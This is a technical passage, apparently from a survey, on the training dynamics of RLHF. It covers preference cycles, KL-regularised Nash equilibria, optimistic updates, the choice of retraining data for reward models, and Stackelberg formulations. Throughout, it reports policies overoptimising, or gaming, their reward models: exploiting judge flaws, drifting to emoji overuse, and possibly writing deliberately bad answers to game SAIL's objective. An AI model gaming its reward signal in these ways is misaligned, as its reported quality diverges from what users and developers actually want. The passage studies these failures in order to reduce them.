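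They proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has an interior equilibrium, almost every trajectory returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. The proof tracks the differences between the actions' cumulative payoffs. An action's payoff depends on the opponent's strategy and not on the player's own, so the motion of these differences preserves volume, and a ball of starting points can never shrink to a single point. The motion also conserves a quantity that keeps trajectories bounded. When the regularizer is negative entropy, this quantity is, up to a constant, the sum of the players' KL divergences from equilibrium, and it plays the same role as the squared radius of the circle in the Dirac-GAN. Poincaré showed in 1890 that bounded motion that preserves volume almost always keeps returning close to where it began.

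The result holds for any h that meets mild conditions, even if the two players use different ones. Regularisation of this kind therefore doesn't stop cycling. It applies h once against a total accumulated over the whole run, whereas a KL penalty towards a fixed reference acts on the policy at every step.

If the game has no interior equilibrium, the players gradually abandon every action that no equilibrium uses, then keep shifting among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. When a policy competes against itself under a frozen judge, it converges to an answer that beats every other answer more than half the time, if there is one. If the judge's preferences among the best answers are circular, the policy cycles, however badly the remaining answers do.

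The average of the players' strategies over time does approach equilibrium. This follows from a bound on *regret*, the average payoff a player lost by not playing the best single action in hindsight. If both players' regret goes to zero in a zero-sum game, their average strategies converge to the set of equilibria. But regret can go to zero equally fast whether the current strategies settle or cycle, so a regret bound gives no information about the *last iterate*, the strategy at the end of training.

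To deploy the average policy instead of the last iterate, developers would have to store every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. Averaging the checkpoints' weights takes less storage but produces a different policy, because a network's output probabilities are not linear in its weights.

### Three answer styles that beat each other in a circle

Suppose a frozen judge prefers style A to style B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. A reward model cannot represent this cycle because it gives each answer a single score.

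Such *intransitive* preferences can arise even when each annotator is consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three equally common types of annotator. Each type has one firm preference between two of three answers and is otherwise indifferent. As a group, they prefer the second answer to the first, the first to the third and the third to the second, each time by two to one. A reward model fitted to their choices favours a single answer, and a tiny change in the mix of annotators changes which one.

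Let a, b and c be the shares of the three styles in the policy's answers, and let the reward for each style be its win rate against the current policy. In very small steps, the multiplicative rule gives

$$\dot a = 0.2\,a(b-c), \qquad \dot b = 0.2\,b(c-a), \qquad \dot c = 0.2\,c(a-b)$$

The product of the three shares, abc, never changes, so the policy moves round a closed loop. Starting from 50% A and 25% each of B and C, it shifts towards C, which beats A, then towards B and then back to A. Each style's share swings between 19% and 50%. A small loop takes about 54 units of time. Over a full loop, each share averages exactly one third. This is because log a changes at the rate 0.2(b − c) and returns to its starting value, so b and c must have the same average. The same argument applies to the other pairs.

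With finite steps, the policy spirals outwards. At η = 1, a small displacement from the equal mix grows by 0.66% per step, doubling about every 105 steps, or roughly two laps. Far from that mix, the policy writes almost entirely in one style for long stretches before switching to the style that beats it. A run that stopped during one of these stretches would look as if it had collapsed.

Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty to the contest. In the notation used for RLHF above, the regularised preference for policy π over π′ is

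$$P_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) + \beta\,D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

They proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any positive β. It satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\,\exp\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\beta\big)$$

This resembles the closed form for a fixed reward, except that the reward is now a win rate against the solution itself. Economists call a state like this a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player favours better choices without always making the best one.

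In the three-style example, the penalty turns the loop into an inward spiral. If the reference policy writes all three styles equally often, the eigenvalues at the equal mix change from ±0.115i to −β ± 0.115i. At β = 0.05, a small displacement shrinks to about 7% of its size with each lap. In continuous time, the policy converges to the equilibrium from any starting mix that includes all three styles, and its KL divergence from the equilibrium falls at a rate of at least β.

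A reference policy that uses all three styles equally leaves the equilibrium unchanged, but a real one will usually favour some styles. The table shows what happens when the reference writes 80% A, 10% B and 10% C. In every row with a penalty, the rival that does best against the policy always writes in style C.

| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Best rival's win rate | Time for a small displacement to halve |
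|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 8% | 13% | 64% | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 8% | 34% | 60% | 7 |
| 0.02 | 35% | 26% | 39% | 52% | 35 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | Never; the policy circles |

At β = 0.5 the policy settles almost at once, but a rival can beat it as easily as the rival could beat the reference. At β = 0.02 the policy is nearly unbeatable, but it settles 25 times more slowly, and a short run might show mostly rotation. The penalty strength β also limits how large the step size η can be. At η = 1 with an equal reference, the policy still spirals outwards if β is below about 0.007.

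### Optimistic updates and monotonicity

Changing the update rule can stop the cycling without moving the equilibrium. Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *Training GANs with Optimism*, proposed the *optimistic* update. In terms of the joint update field v from the previous section and the step size h, it is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 2h\,v(w_t) - h\,v(w_{t-1})$$

An ordinary step uses v(w_t). The optimistic step adds the change in v since the previous step, assuming v will change by the same amount again. When two learners circle, this correction turns each step slightly inwards. In the three-style example at η = 1, a small displacement grows by 0.66% per step under the ordinary rule and shrinks by 0.68% under the optimistic one.

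*Extragradient* updates make a similar correction by taking a trial step, computing v there, then returning to the starting point and stepping in that direction. This requires two gradient computations per update, while the optimistic rule needs only one because it reuses the previous gradient.

Daskalakis and colleagues trained a generator to find the mean of a normal distribution against a linear discriminator. Gradient descent ended up cycling around the true mean, while the optimistic update reached it. Momentum, extra discriminator steps and a gradient penalty narrowed the cycle but did not remove it. Their penalty pulled the size of the discriminator's slope towards 1, whereas the damping penalties described earlier pull it towards 0, its value at equilibrium.

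They also proved that in games with payoff xᵀAy and no constraints on x or y, the players' last iterates end up close to the set of equilibria if the step is small enough, and closer for smaller steps. *Interaction Matters* (2018) strengthens this to exponential convergence when A is square and invertible.

*Monotonicity* extends these guarantees to other games. A game is monotone if, for every pair of states w and w′,

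$$\langle v(w') - v(w),\; w' - w\rangle \le 0$$

The left side of the inequality is half the rate of change of the squared distance between w and w′, so two runs that follow v in very small steps from different starting points never get farther apart. For smooth games, the condition holds exactly when the symmetric part S of the Jacobian has no positive eigenvalue anywhere, not just at an equilibrium. The game is strictly monotone if the inequality is strict whenever w and w′ differ.

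*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (Mertikopoulos, Lecouat and colleagues, 2018) shows what each version guarantees in two-player zero-sum games. Its condition, coherence, is slightly weaker than monotonicity because it compares each state only with the solutions. Under the strict version, ordinary updates converge if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, even with noisy gradients. In bilinear games with an interior equilibrium, where the inequality above is an equality, ordinary updates never converge to the equilibrium. Extragradient updates converge under either version if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. With noisy gradients, the convergence theorem for them requires the strict version.

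Every contest between policies under a frozen judge is monotone in the policies' probabilities, even if the judge's preferences are circular. One policy's gain is the other's loss, so the inner product is exactly zero, the borderline case in which ordinary updates circle. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the KL penalty makes the game strictly concave in one policy and strictly convex in the other. The game is then strictly monotone, so the convergence guarantee for ordinary updates with noisy gradients applies. Because gradients in reinforcement learning are always noisy, the KL penalty has stronger theoretical support there than optimism alone.

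Neither guarantee carries over directly to language models, because training adjusts network weights rather than probabilities, and the same game may not be monotone in the weights. Optimistic updates also counter only rotation. In the runaway between answer length and a length bonus described earlier, the unstable eigenvalue is real and positive, so an optimistic step extrapolates the growth.

An optimistic update's forecast also becomes less reliable if the opponent changes a lot between steps. When Daskalakis and colleagues trained GANs to generate DNA sequences, optimistic training did better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. Developers who use optimistic updates with many judge updates per policy update may lose some of the benefit.

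### Policies that train by competing against themselves

Munos and colleagues proposed learning a preference model and then training a policy towards the equilibrium of the game it defines. The preference model takes two answers and estimates how often people prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this estimate doesn't depend on which policy wrote the answers. A reward model's best-fitting scores, however, depend on which answers were compared in its training data. A preference model is therefore easier to freeze, although with finite data it can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

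Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one policy is enough for this contest. If two copies start identical and use the same update, they stay identical, so a single policy can train on its win rate against its own samples. They also proved that the average policy approaches the equilibrium, and does so faster if one policy beats all others by a clear margin. Their practical version compares each new attempt with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones.

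Their experiments include a clear case of cycling. A simulated four-legged robot moved on a plane, and the preference function was based on where it finished. A finishing position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, so every direction lost to another. During training, the robot's finishing position moved in full circles. Averaged over training, the policy covered all directions, as the equilibrium requires, but no single checkpoint did.

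In the same work, the average policy almost exactly matched the equilibrium of a game with three discrete options and circular preferences, while a policy trained on a continually updated reward model typically ended up choosing one option almost every time. Neither test involved language modelling. The theorem is about the average policy, but the practical algorithm returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data. When preferences are circular, which checkpoint that is depends on the opponents in the validation set.

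Munos and colleagues obtained a guarantee for the last iterate by changing the opponent. In their algorithm, Nash-MD, the policy competes against a blend of itself and the reference policy:

$$\pi_t^{mix}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\,\pi_{ref}(y)^{\eta\beta}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^{mix}(y)\,\exp\big(\eta\,P(y\succ\pi_t^{mix})\big)$$

With a suitably shrinking learning rate, the KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T+1)) after T updates. By this bound, about 8,000 updates are enough to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 at β = 0.1, and about 200,000 at β = 0.02. These worst-case figures assume exact updates to a table of probabilities.

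A neural-network version of the algorithm also trained language models to summarise text. In 59% of comparisons, PaLM 2 Large, a separate language model, preferred a model whose opponent gave a weight of one eighth to the initial model over a pure self-play model. Training only against the initial model gave much weaker results. The comparison used final models, with little tuning of each method, and doesn't show whether self-play had been cycling. Testing that would require comparing checkpoints from the same run.

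Later researchers have tried to remove the bias that the penalty introduces. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies extragradient updates to the regularised contest. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) dropped the penalty and used the optimistic version of multiplicative updates. They measured success by the duality gap, here twice the amount by which the best rival's win rate exceeds one half. They proved that, after an initial period, the last iterate approaches an equilibrium of the original contest exponentially fast. In a three-answer game with circular preferences, a policy that started near one pure answer first oscillated and then steadily approached equilibrium.

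Their proof assumes an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability. At such an equilibrium every answer wins exactly half the time against the policy, so the assumption fails if some answer, such as gibberish, loses to every other. A language model can produce any string of tokens, so real contests will rarely meet the assumption unless something restricts the answers to plausible ones. Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated games with 10 or 100 answers, using a small neural network as the policy in the larger games, and lacked the computing resources to test it on a language model. They also cite a proof that last-iterate convergence can be arbitrarily slow for a broad class of algorithms that includes theirs, even with two actions per player.

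These results assume that the learner knows how every answer would do against the current policy. In practice it sees outcomes only for the answers it sampled, which is called *bandit feedback*. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) gives a guarantee under this restriction. The error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of rounds, so reducing it tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. On present evidence, last-iterate convergence is possible in principle under bandit feedback, but the guaranteed rates are too slow to show that a training run of ordinary length has settled.

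### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Several theorems show that no learning rule can find an equilibrium in every game of some class. A developer has one game and one update rule, so these theorems don't establish whether training will converge in that game. Training that never converges can still be predictable. The three-style policy never settles, but its starting point determines its whole path.

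Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth, deterministic and *uncoupled* rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player's update can depend on what the others do but not on their payoff functions. A policy and judge usually update this way even when they are trained together, because the policy's update uses the judge's scores but not the judge's training loss. Uncoupled rules can still converge in particular classes of games. Optimistic updates, for example, are uncoupled and converge in the zero-sum games described above.

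*Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) explains that such proofs usually construct a collection of games and show that no rule in the class succeeds in all of them. It restates a 2006 theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell about simple rules and pure equilibria, but this version requires at least three players, so it does not apply to one policy and one judge. The paper also proves that when there are many players, some simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

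*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis et al., 2022) proves that in some games the long-run behaviour of any dynamics must include something other than Nash equilibria. This holds even for coupled rules with full knowledge of both payoff functions. But *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) points out that the theorem applies to the strictest of several definitions of convergence, and that the proof uses one degenerate game with three actions per player. The theorem therefore rules out a method that converges to Nash equilibria in every game under that definition. It doesn't imply that typical games have the problem, or that the game between a given policy and judge does.

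The result most directly relevant to neural networks concerns min-max problems that lack the convexity of monotone zero-sum games. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) analysed a broad class of methods in current use. They found attractors that contain no stationary point, meaning no point where both players' updates are zero, and built examples with only two variables and almost bilinear payoffs. A run caught in such an attractor keeps moving within a bounded region that contains no equilibrium, and its average over time need not be close to one either. A run that stays in one region for a long time is therefore not evidence enough to conclude that the region contains an equilibrium.

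Hsieh and colleagues also proved that these methods generically end up in sets determined by the average update field and avoid its unstable sets with probability 1. The field's attractors, including those that contain no equilibrium, attract the algorithms with arbitrarily high probability. If developers could map the field for a particular policy and judge, they could work out where a run might end, including any loops it might enter.

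## Choosing what data the reward model is retrained on

Developers can't map the update field of a full-sized policy and reward model, so they learn how a retraining procedure behaves by running it. The oldest procedure retrains the reward model each round on labels for the latest policy's answers, and developers have to decide which earlier data to keep.

### From Atari games to chat models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players. People compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and a reward model learned from all the comparisons so far while the policy kept training. People gave labels quickly at first and then more slowly, which gave the reward model a good start but still let it adapt to new behaviour.

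Christiano and colleagues tested whether the later labels mattered by gathering every comparison at the beginning of training. This version performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. They explain that a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. The labels in this test came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the failure.

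Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the procedure to language models of up to 52 billion parameters. Their reward models were unreliable at high scores, where data was scarce. The team therefore had crowdworkers compare answers from the best current policies, and in each round it trained a new reward model and a new policy on the old and new comparisons together. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team deployed several policy snapshots at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

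They also checked that the benefit did not come simply from having more data. They trained one policy against a reward model built from 44,000 comparisons of early models' answers, and another against a reward model built from an equally large mixture, about a third of which came from the newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Newer answers were also harder to judge. The final reward model agreed with 74% of held-out human choices between early models' answers, but only 67% of choices between the newest policies' answers.

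Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model and more than a million human comparisons, with new ones gathered on the latest version's answers. The reward models kept training on the old comparisons, but the policy did not at first reuse its old training answers. Its third version trained only on the second version's best answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding top answers from all earlier versions fixed the problem, although the report gives no figures. A policy can therefore forget a skill even if its judge has kept all the relevant data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes six rounds of training, the reward model still trained on all available comparisons, while the policy's training on comparisons used only the latest batches.

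### Wolf and colleagues' experiment

Wolf and colleagues tested these choices systematically. Each round of their algorithm has five steps:

1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the labeller picks the better one.
2. The new comparisons are the training data, alone or together with those from earlier rounds.
3. A new reward model trains on this data, always starting from the same initial network.
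4. The policy's reward comes from this model alone or from a combination of all the reward models so far.
5. The policy trains for 6,000 steps from a chosen starting point.

| Choice | Options | Result by round four |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, with the total held constant | Pooling did best, and sampling slightly beat the latest round alone |
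| Reward models | Latest; mean score; lowest score; average of the weights | Similar for small models; mean and lowest score improved with larger ones |
| Policy's starting point | Base policy; last policy; a point between the previous start and the last policy | The base policy was the most robust, and the last policy did worst |

The prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Wolf and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers and treated its score, the *gold score*, as true quality. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per configuration, except for one configuration with four seeds.

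They plotted the gold score against the policy's KL divergence from the base policy, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Their penalty coefficient β was only 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats away lost just 0.02 points of reward, and the penalty did very little to stop it from exploiting its judge. *Llama 2* used coefficients 50 to 100 times as large, though on a differently scaled reward.

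In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at high divergence regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on, as long as the policy restarted from the base. Pooling the comparisons was already ahead in the second round, and its lead was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

Much of this lead may come from the amount of data. By round four, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons and the others had 1,000. Sampling a total of 1,000 comparisons from all rounds isolates the effect of keeping old ones, and it did only slightly better than using the latest comparisons alone. Pooling also takes more computation. Over four rounds, the reward models process 10,000 comparisons per training pass instead of 4,000.

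At the smaller size, combining the reward models was not an adequate substitute for pooling data. Averaging their scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using the mean or lowest score came close to pooling by the fourth round, but both methods require running every past reward model during policy training.

Gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of reward model scores and gold scores, since averages can hide differences on the highest-scoring answers. The distributions were closest when the policy wrote answers like those in the reward model's training data, and in every round they moved apart again as the policy moved away from such answers. Retraining widens the range of answers the reward model can score accurately,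 but a policy optimised hard enough still produces answers outside that range.

### Why pooling should damp the swings

Suppose a policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, the next round of labels corrects that flaw, and the policy moves on to a different one. If the reward model then trains only on the latest answers, it may lose the correction, and the first flaw can return. Pooling data across rounds keeps the comparisons that exposed the first flaw.

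The earlier example of answer length and a length bonus shows the difference. Let x again be the excess length, now in words, and let an answer's true quality be −ax²/2. Suppose the reward model is too simple to represent this curve and can only give a fixed bonus y per word. Trained on pairs of answers with an average excess length of x̄, it learns approximately y = −ax̄. If those answers are too long on average, y is negative, and the reward model scores shorter answers higher even when they are already too short.

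If the base policy's excess lengths follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance s², the closed form for KL-penalised training gives the next policy's average excess length as

$$x_{\text{next}} = m - g\,\bar{x}, \qquad g = \frac{a s^2}{\beta}$$

The table shows the result when the base policy writes 25 words too many and g is 1.5.

| Policy | Excess words, latest data only | Excess words, pooled data |
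|---|---|---|
| Base | 25 | 25 |
| Round 1 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Round 2 | 43.8 | 15.6 |
| Round 3 | −40.6 | 10.9 |
| Round 4 | 85.9 | 10.4 |

If the reward model is retrained on only the latest data, each correction overshoots by more than the last. With pooled data, the policy settles on answers 10 words too long, where the corrected reward balances the KL penalty's pull towards the base policy. The swings die out without pooling only if g is below 1, but pooling makes them eventually die out for any g, because each new round changes the average less. They can still grow at first, as they do for five rounds at g = 10. A more flexible reward model would gain even more from pooling, since comparisons of both long and short answers would let it learn that the best length lies in between.

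Wolf and colleagues discuss the same risk using *performative prediction*, the theory of models whose predictions change the data they later receive. A reward model is stable in this sense if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimised against it leaves it unchanged. Repeated retraining converges to a stable model under certain conditions, one of which limits how much the answers can change when the reward model changes. Reinforcement learning generally violates that condition, because a small change in the reward can greatly change the best policy. In the length example, weakening the KL penalty raises g, which makes the policy change more for the same change in reward.

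Their experiment doesn't establish that pooling worked by damping swings. Policies that restarted from the base improved over the first round even when the reward model used only the latest comparisons. The pooled reward models also had more data, which could explain their benefit. Pooling also slows the response to new problems. If each round contributes equally, a flaw that first appears in the tenth round's answers shows up in at most a tenth of the data.

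Evidence from a much larger system supports pooling as a way to prevent forgetting. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a 70-billion-parameter social chat model that Meta trained to increase user engagement. Each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. On live conversations with annotators, these reward models correctly predicted 50% to 55% of the choices in later batches, which is close to chance. After training on a batch, they correctly predicted 61% to 67% of its choices, and their accuracy on earlier batches stayed about the same or rose. Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility between batches to labelling guidelines that changed little over time. If guidelines change substantially, pooled labels can contradict each other.

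Pooling did not prevent overoptimisation there either. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% on internal ones. In a live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The policy had also begun using far more emojis. These became less frequent after staff changed the annotation guidelines and the data mix, so the correction came partly from people outside the training loop, although Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting.

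### Why a policy may not recover from its last state

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, policies that continued from their last state overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Policies that restarted from the base, with comparisons sampled the same way, improved every round.

Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If a policy uses a good style once in 10,000 answers, a batch of 256 has about a 2.5% chance of including it, so even a perfect reward model could rarely reward it.

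The KL penalty can make this worse when a policy continues training from its last state, because that state becomes the new reference and the penalty pulls the policy back towards its own mistakes.

The labels also become less informative. A Bradley-Terry reward model learns from differences between two answers, so it learns little about a flaw from a pair in which both answers have it. If a proportion q of answers has the flaw, a pair contains exactly one flawed answer with probability 2q(1 − q). That is about 20 pairs in 1,000 when q is 99%, compared with 180 from an earlier policy that had the flaw in 10% of its answers. Pooling keeps those earlier pairs, which also cover the kind of answers a restarted policy writes at first.

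Restarting the policy each round discards its progress, so it has to reach better answers from the same base with the same training budget. As a compromise, Wolf and colleagues started each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights. On average, this method improved steadily, but it didn't catch up with full restarts in four rounds, and the most overoptimised seeds didn't recover. It did better with the larger reward model. Bai and colleagues, Nie and colleagues, and *Llama 2* all trained each new version from an earlier base model.

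A different update rule may reduce the need for restarts. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on simulated choices. One method, which pooled the data and restarted both models after every 25,600 choices, beat a single round of training on the base policy's answers. They note that retraining more often helps more but uses more compute. Another method updated both models continuously. Earlier versions of it eventually collapsed in quality, but adding a small positive constant to every reward signal prevented this without a lower learning rate.

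### Retraining without new human labels

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers update the reward model without them. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy against the current reward model, then has the old and new policies answer the same prompts. It then trains the reward model on each pair of answers, with the new policy's answer marked as better.

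This label relies on the policy update having been an improvement. If the policy had instead exploited a flaw in the reward model, retraining could reinforce that flaw. Shi and colleagues discard pairs in which the current reward model strongly prefers the old answer. They also keep the policy checkpoint that wins most often against the old policy, and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. But both safeguards rely on the same reward model, which also decides the wins, so neither can catch an error that the model doesn't detect.

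In a short run starting from Llama 3 8B, two policy updates with one reward-model update between them raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, from 23.1% to 54.1%. Three policy updates against a frozen reward model raised it to 47.2%. GPT-4 judged these answers, and neither trained model could influence its verdicts. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of harder technical questions, the lead was smaller, 38.4% to 34.7%. The higher-scoring policy's answers there were also about a fifth longer, which may have raised its score.

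Here too, the best version mixed the new pairs with older comparisons that the original reward model had labelled. Training only on the new pairs slightly reduced the reward model's accuracy, while training only on the older comparisons lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 6.3 points. Shi and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, restarting both models from their base versions and using the trained ones only to generate data. Both models improved again, but the researchers warn that the policy may overoptimise if the iterations continue without limit.

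Another approach keeps the old human labels but changes how much each one counts. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses importance weights, which make a comparison count for more when its answers are more likely under the current policy than under the policy that wrote them. In theory, this gives a consistent estimate of the reward model that would result from labelling the current policy's answers.

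However, these weights can become so extreme that a few comparisons dominate training. If the current policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old policy did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 17,000. Reweighting also can't supply verdicts on answers that the old policy never wrote. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead adapts the reward model's training to the current policy's answers as the policy learns. This sped up training and improved true reward on a separate test set, again without new preference labels.

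### What a small simulated labeller can show

The simulated labeller in Wolf and colleagues' experiment follows *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023). Coste and colleagues explain that the labeller is usually much larger than the reward model because human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully. With a simulated labeller, researchers can score thousands of answers from every checkpoint and so measure overoptimisation directly. They can also change one choice at a time and repeat the run with many seeds. Doing this with people would be too expensive.

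But this labeller is itself a reward model, so the experiment can't reveal cycles caused by circular human preferences. If the policy exploits a flaw in the labeller, the gold score rises as if quality had improved.

Annotators also disagree with one another, so a team that tests a reward model only against single annotators' choices could miss most of its improvement. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models against one annotator's choice per pair, training raised accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where three annotators agreed, the same kind of model improved from 66.8% to about 71%.

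Model size also limits the conclusions. Wolf and colleagues' reward models were smaller than the policy they judged, whereas Nie and colleagues' were as large as their policy. Policies tend to overoptimise less against larger reward models, and even going from 70 to 160 million parameters changed how well some methods compared with pooling. The plateau after three rounds and the collapse near 200 nats may therefore not occur in large systems. Asghari and colleagues' simulation used a much larger policy and a labeller based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with some randomness in its choices. But their periodic method always pooled its data, so the simulation didn't test the effect of discarding old comparisons at that scale.

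## Accounting for the policy's influence on the next reward model

All these retraining procedures update the policy as if the reward model were fixed, but an update that raises the score now can lower it after the reward model is retrained. Some researchers account for this effect in the policy updates by treating training as a game in which one player moves first and plans for the other's response.

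### Leaders and followers

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a choice, anticipating that a follower will see it and play a best response. If the follower always has exactly one best response, the leader does at least as well as at any Nash equilibrium, because it could commit to its equilibrium strategy. In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) treat such problems as bilevel optimisation. The leader chooses x to minimise f(x, y), where y must solve the follower's own problem for that x.

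Either learner can lead. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, made the reward model the leader and the policy the follower. For language models, Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, write this version as

$$\min_r\; -\mathbb{E}_{y_w,\,y_l\sim\pi_r^*}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \pi_r^*=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

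Here y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other answer, and σ converts a score difference into a Bradley-Terry probability. The loss evaluates the reward model r on answers from the policy that training on r would produce. Computing how that policy changes with r requires second derivatives and a matrix inverse. Chakraborty and colleagues report needing up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods on simulated robot tasks.

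SAIL avoids the matrix inverse. The closed form for the best policy under a fixed reward can be solved for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the score difference, so the two-level problem becomes a single objective in the policy. If the answers came from a fixed dataset, this would be *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Because they come from the policy, the gradient has an extra term, which favours pairs that the implied reward ranks correctly and confidently. Ding and colleagues note that this pushes the two answers to be as different as possible. A policy could do this by writing some clearly bad answers, since the leader's objective here measures how predictable the labels are rather than how good the answers are.

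In their tests with Llama 3 8B, the best-scoring variant had a win rate of 50.4% against the dataset's preferred answers, compared with 39.1% for DPO. But DPO trained only on fixed data, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra term from the benefit of fresh answers. In a smaller model, the same variant became unstable when the policy supplied more than about 30% of the data or the extra gradient had too much weight. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason. When only the policy's last layer is trained, the paper can guarantee that SAIL's objective has a single well-defined peak only within a distance of about 0.174/β from the starting parameters. Adding a strong enough penalty D_KL(π_ref‖π), which swaps the two policies in the usual KL penalty, extends the guarantee to a larger bounded region.

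STA-RLHF, a 2024 method described in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, makes the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. Gauthier and colleagues use the same order. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the leader and follower are both policies, so that game has no retrained reward model. Fully retraining the reward model in each round, which resembles the two time-scale rule for GANs, makes it a follower. This doesn't make the policy a leader, because ordinary policy updates still don't account for the reward model's response.

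### From the chain rule to a bonus for each answer

Let L(θ, φ) be the reward model's training loss on the policy's answers, and let φ\*(θ) be the parameters that minimise it. A policy that leads maximises

$$F(\theta) = \mathcal{J}(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$$

where 𝒥 is the usual average score minus the KL penalty. The policy's parameters θ now enter twice, once through the answers and once through the reward model that those answers produce. By the chain rule,

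$$\nabla_\theta F = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} + \Big(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi \mathcal{J}$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which holds the reward model fixed. The second is what Gauthier and colleagues call the *parameter-steering* gradient. To find dφ\*/dθ, they use the fact that the loss is flat at its minimum, so ∇_φ L(θ, φ\*(θ)) = 0 for every θ. Differentiating this equation with respect to θ gives

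$$\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}+\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}=-\big[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\big]^{-1}\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L$$

This formula is exact but hard to interpret. It becomes clearer with an *influence function*, a tool from statistics that measures how far a model's fitted parameters move when one training example gets slightly more weight. If ℓ is the loss on a single answer and H is the matrix ∇²_φφ L, the influence of answer y is

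$$\mathcal{I}(x,y) = -H^{-1}\nabla_\phi\,\ell(x,y;\phi^*)$$

Making an answer more likely gives it more weight in the next training set. The change in φ\* is therefore an average of influences, each multiplied by the change in the log-probability of its answer. Let ḡ be the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's answers. The steering gradient then has the same form as an ordinary policy gradient:

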